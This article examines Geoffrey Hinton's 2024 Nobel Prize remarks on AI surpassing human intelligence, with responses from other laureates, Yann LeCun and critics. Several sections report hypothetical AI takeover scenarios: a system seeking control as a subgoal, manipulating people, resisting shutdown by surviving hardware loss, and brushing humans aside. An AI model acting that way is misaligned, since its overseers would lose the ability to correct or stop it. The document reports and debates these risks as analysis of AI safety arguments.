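# Geoffrey Hinton's 2024 Nobel Prize Statements on AI Surpassing Human Intellect

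## The prize announcement and the press call of 8 October 2024

On 8 October 2024 the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences awarded that year's Nobel Prize in Physics to John Hopfield of Princeton University and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto for work on artificial neural networks, the technology behind most of today's artificial intelligence (AI). Hinton joined the announcement in Stockholm by telephone and took questions from reporters. He told them that machine learning would have a huge influence, "comparable with the industrial revolution", but that machines would surpass people in intellectual ability rather than physical strength. Live Science's *'It will be comparable with the industrial revolution'* (2024) has the fullest wording. He expected much of this to be wonderful, but said people have "no experience of what it's like to have things smarter than us". Among the possible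 bad consequences, he singled out "the threat of these things getting out of control".

In clips of the call on Dailymotion (2024), Hinton predicts much better health care and more efficiency in almost every industry, because a person with an AI assistant will get through the same work in much less time. He had been pairing such promises with warnings for more than a year, and he did so again at the Nobel banquet that December.

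### Hinton, neural networks and the grounds for the prize

Hinton, then 76, is a British-Canadian computer scientist whom newspapers often call the godfather of AI. According to Physics World's *John Hopfield and Geoffrey Hinton share the 2024 Nobel Prize for Physics* (2024), he earned a degree in experimental psychology at Cambridge and a doctorate in AI at Edinburgh, worked in the United States, and moved to Toronto in 1987. In an interview on the day of the prize, he said he did not really know what field he was in, and that his aim was to understand the brain.

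A neural network is a computer system made of many simple linked units. Each unit holds a value, and each link has an adjustable number, called its connection strength or weight, that sets how much one unit influences another. The network learns to recognise a face from examples, through many small adjustments to the weights, rather than from rules written by a person. The weights store what it has learned. For decades most AI researchers preferred programs that reason with symbols according to explicit rules, and many told Hinton that neural networks would never work.

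The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences awarded the prize for "foundational discoveries and inventions that enable machine learning with artificial neural networks". Its publication *The Nobel Prize in Physics 2024* (2024) explains the two inventions behind the award. Hopfield's network, from 1982, stores patterns and recovers them from damaged copies. Training sets the connection strengths so that each stored image has a low value of a quantity that works like energy in a magnetic material. Given a distorted image, the network updates its units step by step, lowering this energy, until it reaches the stored image most like the input.

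Hinton started from that network when he developed the Boltzmann machine with Terry Sejnowski in the 1980s. The machine typically has a visible layer of units for input and output and a hidden layer behind it. It uses a principle from statistical physics, that the energy of a state determines its probability. Training makes the machine likely to produce patterns that resemble its examples, so it can classify images and generate new ones of the same type.

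Modern chatbots do not depend on either device. Hinton told the New York Times that today's models came from another technique, backpropagation, which has less to do with physics (Metz, 2024, *The Godfather of AI*). Backpropagation uses a network's errors to correct its connection strengths. He compared the Boltzmann machine to an enzyme because it got researchers over the barrier of training networks with many layers, after which they no longer needed it.

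The commercial breakthrough came in 2012, when Hinton and two of his students, Ilya Sutskever and Alex Krizhevsky, built a network that won a major image-recognition competition. Hinton called it "kind of the way the dam broke" in an interview for the University of Edinburgh. Google bought his company the following year for $44 million (Fortune, 2023). He then divided his time between Google and the University of Toronto until he resigned from Google in spring 2023.

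Hinton resigned from Google partly to warn about AI, which is the reason press accounts usually give. DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023) quotes him as saying that he left so he could talk about the dangers "without considering how this impacts Google", and reports his view that the company had acted very responsibly. A year later he gave several reasons in a conversation transcribed in Digital Watch's *Keynote interview with Geoffrey Hinton (remote) and Nicholas Thompson (in-person)* (2024). One was that he was 75 and had decided to retire anyway. Another was that early in 2023 he had become convinced that digital systems can share what they learn in a way brains cannot, and would overtake people sooner than he had thought.

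### Which remark belongs to which occasion

Hinton spoke on at least five occasions on 8 October, and reports of the day often confuse them. The call from Stockholm reached him at about one in the morning, in a cheap California hotel with no internet connection. The press call was at about three. Around the same time, he spoke to Adam Smith of the Nobel Prize website, in an interview that Nobel Prize Outreach's *Geoffrey Hinton* (2024) prints in full. He then spoke to newspapers and broadcasters. The University of Toronto's *‘Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton’s Nobel Prize makes headlines around the world* reports that at one point he was switching between the New York Times and the BBC. The university held its own virtual press conference that evening.

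Reports differ on the wording of Hinton's industrial revolution remark. Live Science has "it will be comparable", as does a description of news footage on Tegna, which places the words in the telephone call to Stockholm. The Associated Press story, in ABC News' *Pioneers in artificial intelligence win the Nobel Prize in physics*, has "would be". The University of Toronto's *Geoffrey Hinton wins Nobel Prize in Physics* (2024) also places the remark in the Academy's call and matches the other two on its second half, "it's going to exceed people in intellectual ability". The BBC's *'Godfather of AI' shares Nobel Physics Prize* (2024) has a looser version, in which AI is going to be "like the Industrial Revolution" and will exceed "our intellectual capabilities". Hinton may have repeated the thought when he spoke to the BBC, as the university's survey of the coverage reports, or a reporter may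 have written it down from memory. The meaning is the same in either case, but the first version is the better one to quote.

It is less clear where Hinton made another much-quoted remark. Jersey Evening Post's *Geoffrey Hinton warns of AI's growing danger after Nobel Prize win* (2024) quotes him as saying that "quite a few good researchers" expect AI to become more intelligent than people within 20 years, and that there are very few cases of something less intelligent controlling something more intelligent. He most likely made both remarks at the university's press conference. Hetzner (2024), in *New Nobel Prize winner, AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton, says he’s proud*, includes the first in a report on that event, and the Jersey story puts both next to a comment about sceptics of neural networks that Hinton made there. On the same day, he also warned of more phishing, fake videos and political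 interference.

On the press call, a reporter asked Hinton whether he regretted his work. In 2023 he had told the New York Times that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done it. He now distinguished guilt over something you knew at the time you should not do from regret over a choice you would make again in the same circumstances, although it may turn out badly. He admitted only to the second kind, and the outcome he feared was "systems more intelligent than us that eventually take control". Some headlines had suggested a much stronger confession. In a June 2025 podcast interview, transcribed by The Singju Post (2025), he said he felt no particular guilt because forty years earlier nobody working on these systems had any idea that progress would come so fast.

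The other answer concerned GPT-4, then one of OpenAI's best-known large language models, which are neural networks that learn from huge amounts of text to predict and produce language. Hinton said he asked it whenever he wanted to know anything. He did not totally trust it, because it can hallucinate (make things up), but "on almost everything it's a not very good expert", and he found that very useful. This modest assessment is consistent with his larger claim, since he told reporters that AI was going to exceed people in intellectual ability, not that it already had.

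### Testing the industrial revolution comparison

On the call, Hinton compared AI to the industrial revolution in only a couple of sentences, and his reasoning is easier to follow in the June 2025 interview. The industrial revolution replaced muscle, and he gives the example that nobody can make a living digging ditches by hand when a machine digs so much better. But people whose strength had lost its market value could move into mental work, because a machine that dug or lifted could not keep accounts, read an order or decide where the ditch should go. Later technologies often had similarly mild effects. Hinton cites the automatic teller machine, after which many bank tellers kept their jobs and did more interesting things.

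He thinks AI is different because, if it can do all "mundane intellectual labor", it will also be able to do most of the new jobs it creates, and a person would have to be very skilled to have a job it couldn't do. He said in May 2024 that plumbing would last longer than most professions because AI was worst at physical manipulation, though it was improving quickly at that too.

The effect on jobs then depends largely on demand. Hinton's niece answers letters of complaint to a health service. Each letter used to take her 25 minutes, but now a chatbot drafts the reply and she checks it, which takes five. If the number of complaints stays the same, the service needs only a fifth of the staff. Hinton concedes that health care is different, because if doctors became five times as efficient, people would happily use five times as much of it. He believes that most jobs are more like his niece's.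 This is the weakest part of his argument, since it is further from his expertise than predicting what AI will be able to do, and a family anecdote can't replace economic data from each industry on how much demand grows when a service becomes cheaper.

In the reported remarks from the press call, Hinton described efficiency gains from AI as a benefit and did not predict mass unemployment. Earlier in 2024, however, he had told the BBC's *Newsnight* that the extra wealth would go to the rich and not to those who lost their jobs, and that the British government would have to introduce a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone.

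The comparison fails on control as well as on jobs, and control was central to what Hinton said on the call. A steam engine could be stronger than a hundred labourers, but it had no aims of its own, so people never had to ask whether its strength would put it in charge. Hinton fears that they will have to ask this about machines more intelligent than they are. If he is right, the industrial revolution gives some idea of the size of the change but very little guidance on how to keep control of it.

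### Safety research and the hope of being believed

In the telephone interview, Smith asked Hinton what would allay such fears. Hinton said everybody knows the remedy for climate change, which is to stop burning carbon, but the political will and the cooperation of large, profitable companies are missing. He knew of no such remedy for AI. He was thinking mainly of the "existential threat", his term for the danger that AI more intelligent than people will take over or wipe them out. He thought people had the next few years to find out whether there was any way to deal with it.

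Hinton recommended research on AI safety, though by his own account it might fail. In the telephone interview, he said governments could force the big companies to spend a lot more of their resources on safety, so that a company like OpenAI could not put it "on the back burner". At the university's press conference, he added that many of the best young researchers should work on AI safety and that governments should make large companies provide the computing facilities for it, according to the University of Toronto's *In his words* (2024). Providing computing facilities is the more practical proposal, since few universities can pay for computing on the scale that the companies use. In the telephone interview, Hinton did not say how much companies should spend or how a government would distinguish safety research from ordinary product work.

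Smith suggested a precedent in the Asilomar conferences, where biologists discussed the dangers of their new techniques. Hinton admired the agreement they reached but expected a similar one on AI to be much harder, because AI has many more practical uses than techniques like cloning. He told the Globe and Mail the same day that nobody would ever stop the development of AI, because it would do so much good in areas like health care.

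He hoped that the prize would get him a better hearing, telling Metz that people might now take him more seriously. He told Smith that it might make him more credible when he says that language models "really do understand what they're saying", a claim that linguists of Noam Chomsky's school regard as nonsense. The two hopes are connected, because anyone who thinks that a chatbot merely shuffles words has less reason to worry about it taking control. A prize for inventions of the 1980s is not evidence that chatbots understand language or that they might take control. BetaKit's *‘AI godfather’ Geoffrey Hinton co-wins 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics* (2024) reports him as saying that the Nobel committee had also recognised his advocacy for AI safety. The citation mentions only discoveries and inventions, although the committee's chair, Ellen Moons, spoke of concerns about the technology's rapid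 development.

### The student who "fired Sam Altman"

Early in the university's press conference, Hinton thanked his mentors and then his students, who he said were much cleverer than he was and had gone on to do great things. He said he was particularly proud that one of them had "fired Sam Altman", the chief executive of OpenAI. Asked later to explain, he said that over time Altman had turned out to be "much less concerned with safety than with profits", which Hinton thought was unfortunate.

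The student was Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and became its chief scientist. In November 2023 he, Helen Toner and two other members of the nonprofit board that controlled the company dismissed Altman. According to Hetzner, Sutskever quickly regretted his part in the dismissal that Hinton later praised, and Altman was back in his post within days. Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024 and now leads Safe Superintelligence, a company that aims to develop AI safely.

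Others had made similar complaints about Altman's priorities. Hetzner mentions a former leader of OpenAI's safety team who said that Altman had starved it of resources. Toner instead accused Altman of lying. In June 2025 Hinton said that he did not know Altman and that Sutskever, with whom he still has lunch occasionally, does not talk to him about what happened at OpenAI. He was fairly sure that the company had promised a significant fraction of its computing power to safety research and then reduced that fraction. Beyond that, he was judging from Sutskever's character and Altman's public statements. He thought Altman had come to express less alarm over the years for reasons of money and power.

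## The December 2024 statements and the argument behind them

Hinton spoke about the dangers of AI at least three times while he was in Stockholm to collect the prize in December 2024. On 6 December he recorded an interview, now available as the Nobel Prize's *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*. On 7 December he took questions at a press conference with laureates in chemistry and economics, and on 10 December he gave his banquet speech after the award ceremony. In his Nobel lecture on 8 December he explained Boltzmann machines and did not discuss his worries about AI.

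The speech is three short paragraphs long, and BetaKit's *Geoffrey Hinton decries tech companies chasing "short-term profits"* prints it in full. Hinton had no time to argue for its claims. He gave his reasons in the interview, the press conference and his lectures from 2023 and early 2024.

### The banquet speech

Hinton began with the kind of AI that the physics and chemistry committees had both honoured that year. He said it "excels at modeling human intuition rather than human reasoning". He did not define intuition, but he seems to have meant judgements like recognising a face, which nobody could write down as explicit steps. The contrast fits his long dispute with researchers who preferred symbols and rules. In the interview he compared their resistance to neural networks with the way geologists once dismissed continental drift.

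He then predicted that intelligent assistants would raise productivity in almost all industries, which would be "a wonderful advance for all humanity" if everyone shared the benefits equally. He had been less hopeful about equal sharing in the interview four days earlier. There he put job losses first among the short-term risks and said that when AI raises productivity, some people lose their jobs and others get rich. He did not know what to do about this.

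The second paragraph of the speech lists short-term risks of AI. Hinton said three were already happening. AI had created divisive echo chambers by feeding people content that makes them indignant, authoritarian governments were using it for mass surveillance, and criminals were using it for phishing. He said that in the near future AI may also be used to create terrible new viruses, and weapons that decide by themselves whom to kill or maim.

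Hinton said in the interview that AI would soon make it relatively easy to design a virus like Covid, so that "one crazy person can cause endless chaos". He thought companies increased this risk by releasing the weights of large models, because anyone can then download a model and train it further for their own purposes.

He was most pessimistic about lethal autonomous weapons. "There isn't going to be any regulation there," he told the press conference, according to rdnewsNOW's *Nobel recipient Geoffrey Hinton wishes he thoughts of AI safety sooner* (2024). He pointed out that European AI rules have a clause exempting military uses. BSS's *Nobel laureates urge strong AI regulation* (2024) also reports his explanation that governments are unwilling to regulate themselves while the main arms suppliers are in a race. He named the United States, China, Russia, Britain and Israel, and rdnewsNOW's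 longer version adds "possibly even Sweden, though I don't know". Although he expected no regulation of these weapons, he told the banquet three days later that all the short-term risks, weapons included, needed "urgent and forceful attention" from governments.

In the interview, Hinton raised two risks that he left out of the speech. He said fake videos were already corrupting elections. He also discussed bias, which worried him less than it worried other people. A model trained on records in which white prisoners got parole and black prisoners did not will repeat the pattern. But researchers can freeze the model's weights and measure its discrimination, whereas people behave better when they notice they are being measured. He called this "the Volkswagen effect", after the carmaker whose vehicles ran cleaner during emissions tests. He thought the sensible aim was a system much less biased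 than the one it replaces.

In the third paragraph, Hinton turned to the existential threat that he said "will arise when we create digital beings that are more intelligent than ourselves". He said "when" rather than "if", and gave no date. He said that nobody knew whether people could stay in control, and that there was now evidence that companies motivated by short-term profits would not put safety first. He called for urgent research on how to prevent the new beings from wanting to take control, and ended by saying that they "are no longer science fiction".

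### The 1,200% rise in phishing

To support his claim about phishing, Hinton said in the interview that attacks rose by 1,200% "last year", meaning 2023, probably in large part because language models make phishing more effective. He named no source, but the figure most likely comes from a press release by SlashNext, a company that sells protection against malicious messages. SlashNext (2023) reported a 1,265% increase in malicious phishing emails between the last quarter of 2022 and the third quarter of 2023. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and SlashNext's chief executive, Patrick Harr, said the timing was no coincidence.

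The Anti-Phishing Working Group (APWG), an industry association that mainly counts phishing websites, found no comparable increase. Its *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 4th Quarter 2022* gives 1,350,037 for that quarter. By the third quarter of 2023 the number had fallen about 26%, to 999,956, according to APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 4th Quarter 2023* (2024). SlashNext reported its surge over the same period. APWG's annual total rose by about 6%, from 4.7 million in 2022 to just under 5 million in 2023. Part of the fall in mid-2023 was unrelated to AI and happened because Freenom, a service that phishers relied on for free web addresses, had stopped giving them out.

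Both counts could be right. Thousands of emails can lead to a single website, and a criminal with a chatbot could send far more emails without building more sites. But the APWG also counts the different subject lines of the phishing emails people report to it, and those fell too. Its monthly figures add up to about 253,000 for the last quarter of 2022 and about 68,000 for the last quarter of 2023. Hinton's 1,200% comes from one security company with something to sell, and it is a poor guide to how much phishing grew worldwide. His statement at the banquet that criminals were already using AI for phishing does not depend on that figure.

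### When AI might become smarter than people

The interviewer asked Hinton how long it would be before AI outsmarts us. He guessed there was "a 50% chance" that AI would become smarter than us in five to 20 years. He said it might take much longer, and it was just possible that it would take a bit less time. Then he remembered making the same guess a year earlier and changed it to "between four and 19 years". The correction was sound, since a forecaster who has learned nothing new should keep the predicted dates fixed, so the time remaining should shrink each year. At the press conference the next day, he again said five to 20 years.

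He had given a similar forecast on 19 February 2024 in the Romanes Lecture, an annual public lecture at Oxford. Analytics India Magazine's *Superintelligence Timeline Now Shrinks to 20 Years* quotes him as giving a probability of 0.5 that AI would become smarter than people "maybe in the next 20 years". The forecasts correspond to the following calendar years.

| Occasion | Forecast | Calendar years |
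|---|---|---|
| Romanes Lecture, February 2024 | 50% within 20 years | by early 2044 |
| Interview, 6 December 2024 | 50%, in five to 20 years | late 2029 to late 2044 |
| Same interview, corrected | four to 19 years | late 2028 to late 2043 |
| Press conference, 7 December 2024 | could arrive in five to 20 years | late 2029 to late 2044 |

It is unclear what the 50% covers. Taken literally, the interview answer puts half the probability inside the window. If "just possible" means, say, 5% for an earlier date, that leaves 45% for a later one. At Oxford, the 50% seems to cover everything up to the twenty-year mark, which would leave the other half for later. He also said in the interview that it was "quite likely" to have happened within 20 years, which sounds like more than 50%. The differences are small, and on any of these readings Hinton thought there was a large chance that AI would still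 not be smarter than people in the early 2040s. Headlines that give only the window omit this. The forecast is also very hard to prove wrong, because he left room for dates on both sides of the window.

The word "smarter" is a bigger problem, because Hinton did not say whether AI has to beat an average person or the best specialist, or at which tasks. At Oxford he distinguished AI that is smarter than us, perhaps within 20 years, from AI that is "much smarter", probably within a hundred. rdnewsNOW, however, applies the forecast of five to 20 years to superintelligence, which it defines as surpassing even the smartest people. Worth reports that when a moderator at a later conference in Las Vegas asked about AI that "vastly outsmarts humans", Hinton said most experts expected it in the same five to 20 years. AI could reach these thresholds years apart, so anyone checking the forecast has to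 choose one first.

Whatever the threshold, Hinton now expected it much sooner than he once had. Analytics India Magazine puts his earlier estimate at 30 to 50 years, and the University of Oxford's *Romanes Lecture* (2024) puts it at up to a century. At the press conference, he repeated his October answer about regret but added that superintelligence was coming faster than he had expected and said, "I wish I'd thought about safety earlier". In the interview, he recalled that Alan Turing had seen the problem in the early 1950s and, in Hinton's paraphrase, had implied that once machines get smarter than us "we're finished". He said that most people do not think about such a problem until it gets close.

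### Why he calls them "digital beings"

Hinton did not explain the phrase in the speech. The explanation is in his 2023 lectures, and the same idea had changed his mind about timing that year. An ordinary digital computer keeps software separate from hardware, so a network with a given set of weights runs the same way on any suitable machine. This requires a lot of energy and very precise manufacturing.

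Another way of computing is closer to biology. CSER's *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023), the abstract of a talk he gave in Cambridge that May, describes low-power analog hardware that learns by exploiting the quirks of one particular device. What it learns is useless to any other device and is lost when the hardware dies, so Hinton calls this kind of computation mortal. People have the same limitation, since a teacher cannot copy the connection strengths in her brain into a pupil's. The pupil has to imitate what she says and does, and in Hinton's words "education is a slow and painful process".

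Digital copies have a much faster method. Suppose that N copies of a network all start with the same weights, w. Each studies different data and works out its own change to the weights, from Δw₁ for the first copy to Δw_N for the last. Every copy then applies the average of all the changes:

new w = w + (Δw₁ + Δw₂ + … + Δw_N) / N

The copies are now identical again, and each has learned something from all N sets of data although it has seen only one. In the abstract of *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, a lecture at MIT that autumn, Hinton (2023) gives this as the reason chatbots can learn thousands of times more than any one person. He added at Oxford that GPT-4 held all this knowledge in "about 2% of the weights" that the brain has.

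This is the strongest part of his case. The method depends only on the copies being identical, which two brains never are, and it explains how a chatbot can know something about almost every subject. It is weaker evidence that AI will be more intelligent, because a system can know a great deal and still reason badly. Hinton's wording allowed for this. In both abstracts he wrote that digital computation was "probably" far better at acquiring knowledge and "may soon" be much more intelligent than us. The sharing also happens during training. Copies of a finished chatbot with fixed weights learn nothing from one another's conversations until the company trains the model again.

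Digital copying also matters for control. The June 2025 abstract for the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* includes Hinton's point that such a system can survive the destruction of its hardware as long as somebody has stored the connection strengths. Switching off one machine would therefore not be enough to stop it. None of this shows that the systems are "beings" with wishes of their own, a further claim that his argument about control depends on.

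### Whether people could stay in control

Hinton gave the argument at most length in the interview. It has four steps:

1. People are making AI that will become more intelligent than they are. He said that leading researchers disagree about when this will happen but hardly at all about whether it will.
2. There are very few known cases of something less intelligent controlling something more intelligent.
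3. Nobody programs a trained neural network line by line, so its makers cannot simply write obedience into it.
4. People therefore cannot assume that they will stay in control, and should do a lot of basic research on the question now.

Hinton had only one good counterexample to the second step, a baby controlling its mother. It did not reassure him, because a mother is not much more intelligent than her baby, and it still took a great deal of evolution to give the baby this control.

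In the third step, Hinton replies to people who think we will be able to control these systems because we build them. Engineers write a program that tells the network how to learn, but the network then extracts its structure from data, and nobody designed the result or knows exactly how it will behave. He thought the remaining means of control were like a parent's: reward, punishment and, above all, good example. He complained that the big chatbots learn from all the text companies can get, including the diaries of serial killers, which no parent would use to teach a child to read.

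This reply is strong because it rests on how engineers build neural networks and needs no analogy. It refutes the assumption that whoever makes a machine can control it. It does not show that training will fail, and parents often succeed.

The second step is much weaker. Hinton was generalising from people and animals, which, unlike neural networks, evolved to survive and compete. There are also more exceptions than he allowed, since company boards and elected ministers regularly give orders to people cleverer than themselves. He could answer that the gap in intelligence there is small, as it is between baby and mother, but then almost all the cases with a large gap involve animals. His two family comparisons also give AI opposite roles, as the mother of a human baby in one and the child of human parents in the other.

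Hinton did not say in the interview why an AI would want control, but in May 2023 MIT Sloan quoted him as saying that control is "a very good subgoal because it helps you achieve other goals". More money, computing power or access would help a system with almost any task, so it could seek control without wanting power for its own sake. It might not need robots or weapons, since a system that is good at manipulating people can get them to act for it. Gardels, the editor of Noema Magazine, found a second reason in the Romanes Lecture: if superintelligent systems compete for resources, the most aggressive will win. Hinton was more hopeful in the MIT abstract, where he expected digital intelligences to be less prone to religion and wars because they did not evolve, but competition between them could bring back evolutionary pressures.

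Hinton was more cautious in December than he had been before. He had written in the MIT abstract that if a superintelligence ever wanted control, "it is unlikely that we could stop it", and had said at a talk reported by the University of Toronto, "My guess is that they will take over". In the December interview he called anyone who says it will all be fine "crazy", and said the same of anyone who says that AI will inevitably take over. This more cautious position fits the evidence better. A loose analogy is a poor basis for predicting a takeover, but it is enough to show that nobody has good grounds for confidence, which is all he needs to justify his call for research.

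### The "evidence" about profit-driven companies

Hinton did not say at the banquet what evidence he had that such companies would not put safety first. The most likely example is OpenAI, which he named in October when he told Nobel Prize Outreach that governments should stop firms from neglecting safety research. He was also openly proud of Sutskever's part in dismissing Altman. Nineteen days after the speech, he supported a court brief against OpenAI's plan to become a for-profit company. In a statement published with the brief by Encode (2024), the youth-led group behind it, he said that OpenAI had made safety promises as a nonprofit and should not be able to break them when they became inconvenient.

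The best-documented complaint was about computing power. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "Superalignment" team, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, to find ways of controlling AI more intelligent than people. OpenAI promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". In May 2024 both leaders resigned and OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cited half a dozen anonymous sources who said the team had never received close to that share and that managers routinely refused its requests for more. Leike wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". In September 2024 Saunders (2024), a former OpenAI researcher, told US senators that the team's leaders and many of its key researchers had resigned "after struggling to get the resources they needed".

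OpenAI disputed that it had abandoned the work. It said it was integrating the team's research more deeply into its other research groups, according to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024). In a letter published by the Office of Senator Schatz (2024), senators asked whether the company would honour the 20% pledge. According to NDTV, OpenAI replied that it would do so over several years, and that the pledge had always covered safety work across the company rather than one team.

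The pledge was vague enough to make this hard to settle. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody had defined how to calculate the 20%, so OpenAI could have provided 1% or 2% in each of the first three years and the rest in the fourth. On that reading, nobody could show before July 2027 that OpenAI had broken the pledge. The 20% was also a share of what OpenAI had in July 2023, so it would shrink as a share of the total as the company bought more chips. But the later explanation, that the promise was never meant for one team, is hard to reconcile with an announcement that introduced the team and the pledge together.

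This evidence supports Hinton's claim about OpenAI, since two named insiders and several anonymous ones agree that a safety team lacked resources, but it is weak support for a claim about profit-driven companies in general. In 2023 Hinton himself had said that Google, also a profit-seeking company, had acted very responsibly. OpenAI was also atypical because a nonprofit board still controlled it. That could make the example more worrying, because if a company with such a board and written promises neglected safety, ordinary companies might well do worse. To show that they do, Hinton would have needed figures on what each of them spends on safety, and he offered none.

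## How scientists, economists and industry responded

Some of the first people to answer Hinton in person had also just won Nobel Prizes. In December 2024, several laureates met at the Royal Palace in Stockholm for *Nobel Minds*, a televised round table. The host spoke to six of them: Hinton; the chemistry laureates Demis Hassabis and David Baker; the medicine laureate Gary Ruvkun; and the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. Coconote's automatic transcript does not label the speakers. The host names Hassabis and Ruvkun as they speak, and Baker's remarks can be identified by elimination, but it is not certain which economist made which remark.

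### The laureates' round table

Hinton said that people had "been bettered already" in one respect. He said GPT-4 held much more knowledge than any one person, in about a trillion connections compared with the human brain's 100 trillion or so. This comparison is rough, because OpenAI had not published GPT-4's size and a connection in the brain is more complicated than a single stored number. At Oxford in February, Hinton had put GPT-4 at about 2% of the brain's weights, twice the share given here. His claim was only about knowledge, and it would hold even if his estimate were off by a factor of two.

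Hassabis, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind, agreed with Hinton about knowledge but said he disagreed about how good the systems of the day were. He thought they were weak at planning, reasoning, imagination and creativity, though he expected them to improve rapidly. AI systems have since overcome many of these weaknesses. The disagreement was small even at the time, because Hinton had said only that machines would surpass people in general intelligence, and he named Hassabis among the experts who agreed. Hassabis said that whether machines would end up in charge depended on how people designed and deployed them.

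Ruvkun thought the others were overrating humans, who also make things up and spread false ideas. "Humanity is way overrated," he said. This is a fair reply to people who dismiss chatbots because they hallucinate, but it has no bearing on whether humans could lose control of AI, since that could happen even if humans are unreliable too.

Baker took what he called a contrarian view, that people have always built things that outdo them, such as cars, aeroplanes, calculators and Hassabis's own programs for chess and Go, and that they accept this easily. He did not think people worried about losing control. The host replied that aeroplanes still have human pilots. Baker's argument is weak on this point because each machine he named is better than people at one job, but people still decide what the job is for. His examples show that people can accept being outperformed, which Hinton had not denied.

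One of the economists, probably Acemoglu, said that humans were "incredibly underrated", above all for their ability to learn and act together. He said he would fear the people controlling AI, including those who think they are doing good, before AI itself. Another speaker, probably Robinson, agreed and mentioned misinformation and autonomous weapons. He then asked Hassabis who had any incentive to regulate AI, when politicians were trying to catch up and companies wanted to make money.

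This concern comes from the economists' research. The prize committee honoured Acemoglu, Robinson and Simon Johnson for studies of how institutions affect prosperity. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Nobel Laureates on the Future of AI*, a blog post from the week of the prizes, summarises Acemoglu and Johnson as calling for regulation and political reform rather than trusting technology leaders to be benevolent. Hinton could accept all of this, and in his banquet speech he made the benefits of AI depend on sharing them equally, but he and the economists differ on priorities. If the economists are right, the first task is to limit the power of those who own AI, and a system that obeys its owners perfectly could make that harder.

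Hinton replied by distinguishing the misuse of AI from a takeover by AI. He called misuse "much more urgent" and thought it would be very hard to get states to cooperate against it, because the big defence departments were all developing autonomous weapons and had no intention of stopping. He expected states to cooperate against a takeover, in which AI agents conclude that they can better achieve the goals people gave them if they "just brush us aside", because no government wants that to happen. He said the Chinese Communist Party, for example, wants to be in control itself.

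The second half of this is too hopeful. Governments can share an interest in avoiding a disaster and still race towards it, if each believes that it can control its own systems and that its rivals will not slow down. Climate change, which Hinton had brought up in October, is an example. Hassabis called AI a coordination problem and thought the world had "a few years to get our act together".

At the press conference on 7 December, Hassabis asked for "fast and nimble regulations". According to Business Recorder's *Nobel laureates urge strong AI regulation* (2024), he had been advising governments to build on existing rules for fields such as health care and transport, watch how the technology develops, and adapt quickly. Such rules would suit a medical chatbot, but it is harder to see which existing regulator would be responsible for a general system that resists correction. Hassabis also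 wanted international cooperation for the period when AI approaches human level.

### LeCun and the house cat

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. When the Wall Street Journal asked him in October 2024 whether AI would become smart enough to threaten humanity, he said that was "complete B.S."

TechSpot presents this as a repetition of what LeCun had said the year before, though the timing makes it look like a reply to Hinton's press call. *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity* (Taylor, 2023) reported that he was already calling the idea of an existential threat "preposterously ridiculous" in June 2023. His favourite comparison also predates the prize. According to Slashdot's *AI Threats 'Complete BS' Says Meta Senior Research*, he told a departing OpenAI researcher in May 2024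 that before worrying about how to control systems much smarter than people, we need "the beginning of a hint of a design" for one smarter than a house cat.

Ten days after the prize announcement, LeCun gave his reasons in a lecture at Columbia University that he also did not frame as a reply. *Meta’s Yann LeCun Asks How AIs will Match — and Exceed — Human-level Intelligence* (Currin, 2024) reports his argument that large language models cannot plan because they lack a world model, his term for the ability to predict what a series of actions will lead to. They learn to predict the next word from the words before it, which he called "kind of a hack". He said that many animals plan better than chatbots do, and pointed out that a 17-year-old learns to drive in about 20 hours, while companies with vast amounts of data still had no car that could drive itself everywhere.

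If LeCun was right that language models alone would not reach human-level intelligence, Hinton's danger would be further off. It would still exist, because LeCun also believes that machines can reach that level and wants to build them. His proposed systems would use a world model to plan towards objectives. Hinton's argument about control applies more directly to such systems than to a chatbot, since power could help a planner reach its objectives. LeCun's confidence therefore has to rest on the claim that designers can choose the objectives well and keep the system "steerable and safe", as the title of his lecture put it. His house cat comparison does not justify a dismissal as strong as "complete B.S."

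LeCun and Hinton also disagree about who should have the technology. LeCun ended the lecture by calling for open-source AI, because he thought the main risk was control of AI "by a handful of companies". Hinton thinks releasing the weights of large models helps criminals and terrorists. Both dangers are plausible, and reducing one can increase the other.

### Present harms and the meaning of "understand"

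The day after the announcement, Krietzberg, who edited the newsletter The Deep View, responded to the press call in *The Nobel Prize and the mainstreaming of AI’s X-Risk* ("X-risk" is short for existential risk). He quoted Hinton's remarks about AI getting out of control and called the scenario scientifically dubious. He wrote that researchers on his side worried most that talk of extinction would overshadow harms AI was already doing, such as biased decisions, fraud, deepfake harassment and the exploitation of workers. He thought good rules for existing systems would also prepare society for more powerful ones.

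Most of the experts he quoted had made their comments earlier, about other subjects. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues were responding to a 2023 open letter that asked for a six-month pause in AI development. They objected that the letter's language makes people imagine a mind behind the text and shifts responsibility away from the companies that build the systems. Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, had said that there was no more evidence for existential risk from AI than there had been in 1950.

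The complaint about distraction is a reasonable criticism of press coverage, which dwelt on takeover, but it is less fair to what Hinton said in Stockholm two months later. His banquet speech put the short-term risks first, and at the round table he called them more urgent. Neither side offered figures showing that attention to one kind of risk reduces attention to the other. The point about responsibility is stronger, because a company that can describe a harmful failure as the act of a "digital being" has an excuse that the maker of a faulty car does not.

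Krietzberg also denied that language models understand what they produce. He argued that they work well on cases like those in their training data and badly on new ones, and he cited neuroscience research showing that the brain's language system is almost inactive during many kinds of thinking. That research shows that language and thought are separate in the human brain, but it does not show what a network has to learn to predict text well.

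Hinton told the American programme *60 Minutes* in 2023 that nobody can predict the next word really accurately without understanding the sentence. In *Living with Alien Beings*, the abstract of a talk at MIT, he calls it a "crazy idea" that language models are just stochastic parrots, a phrase that Bender, Gebru and colleagues coined for systems that string words together without regard to meaning. He also rejects the idea that AI cannot have subjective experience or genuine desires.

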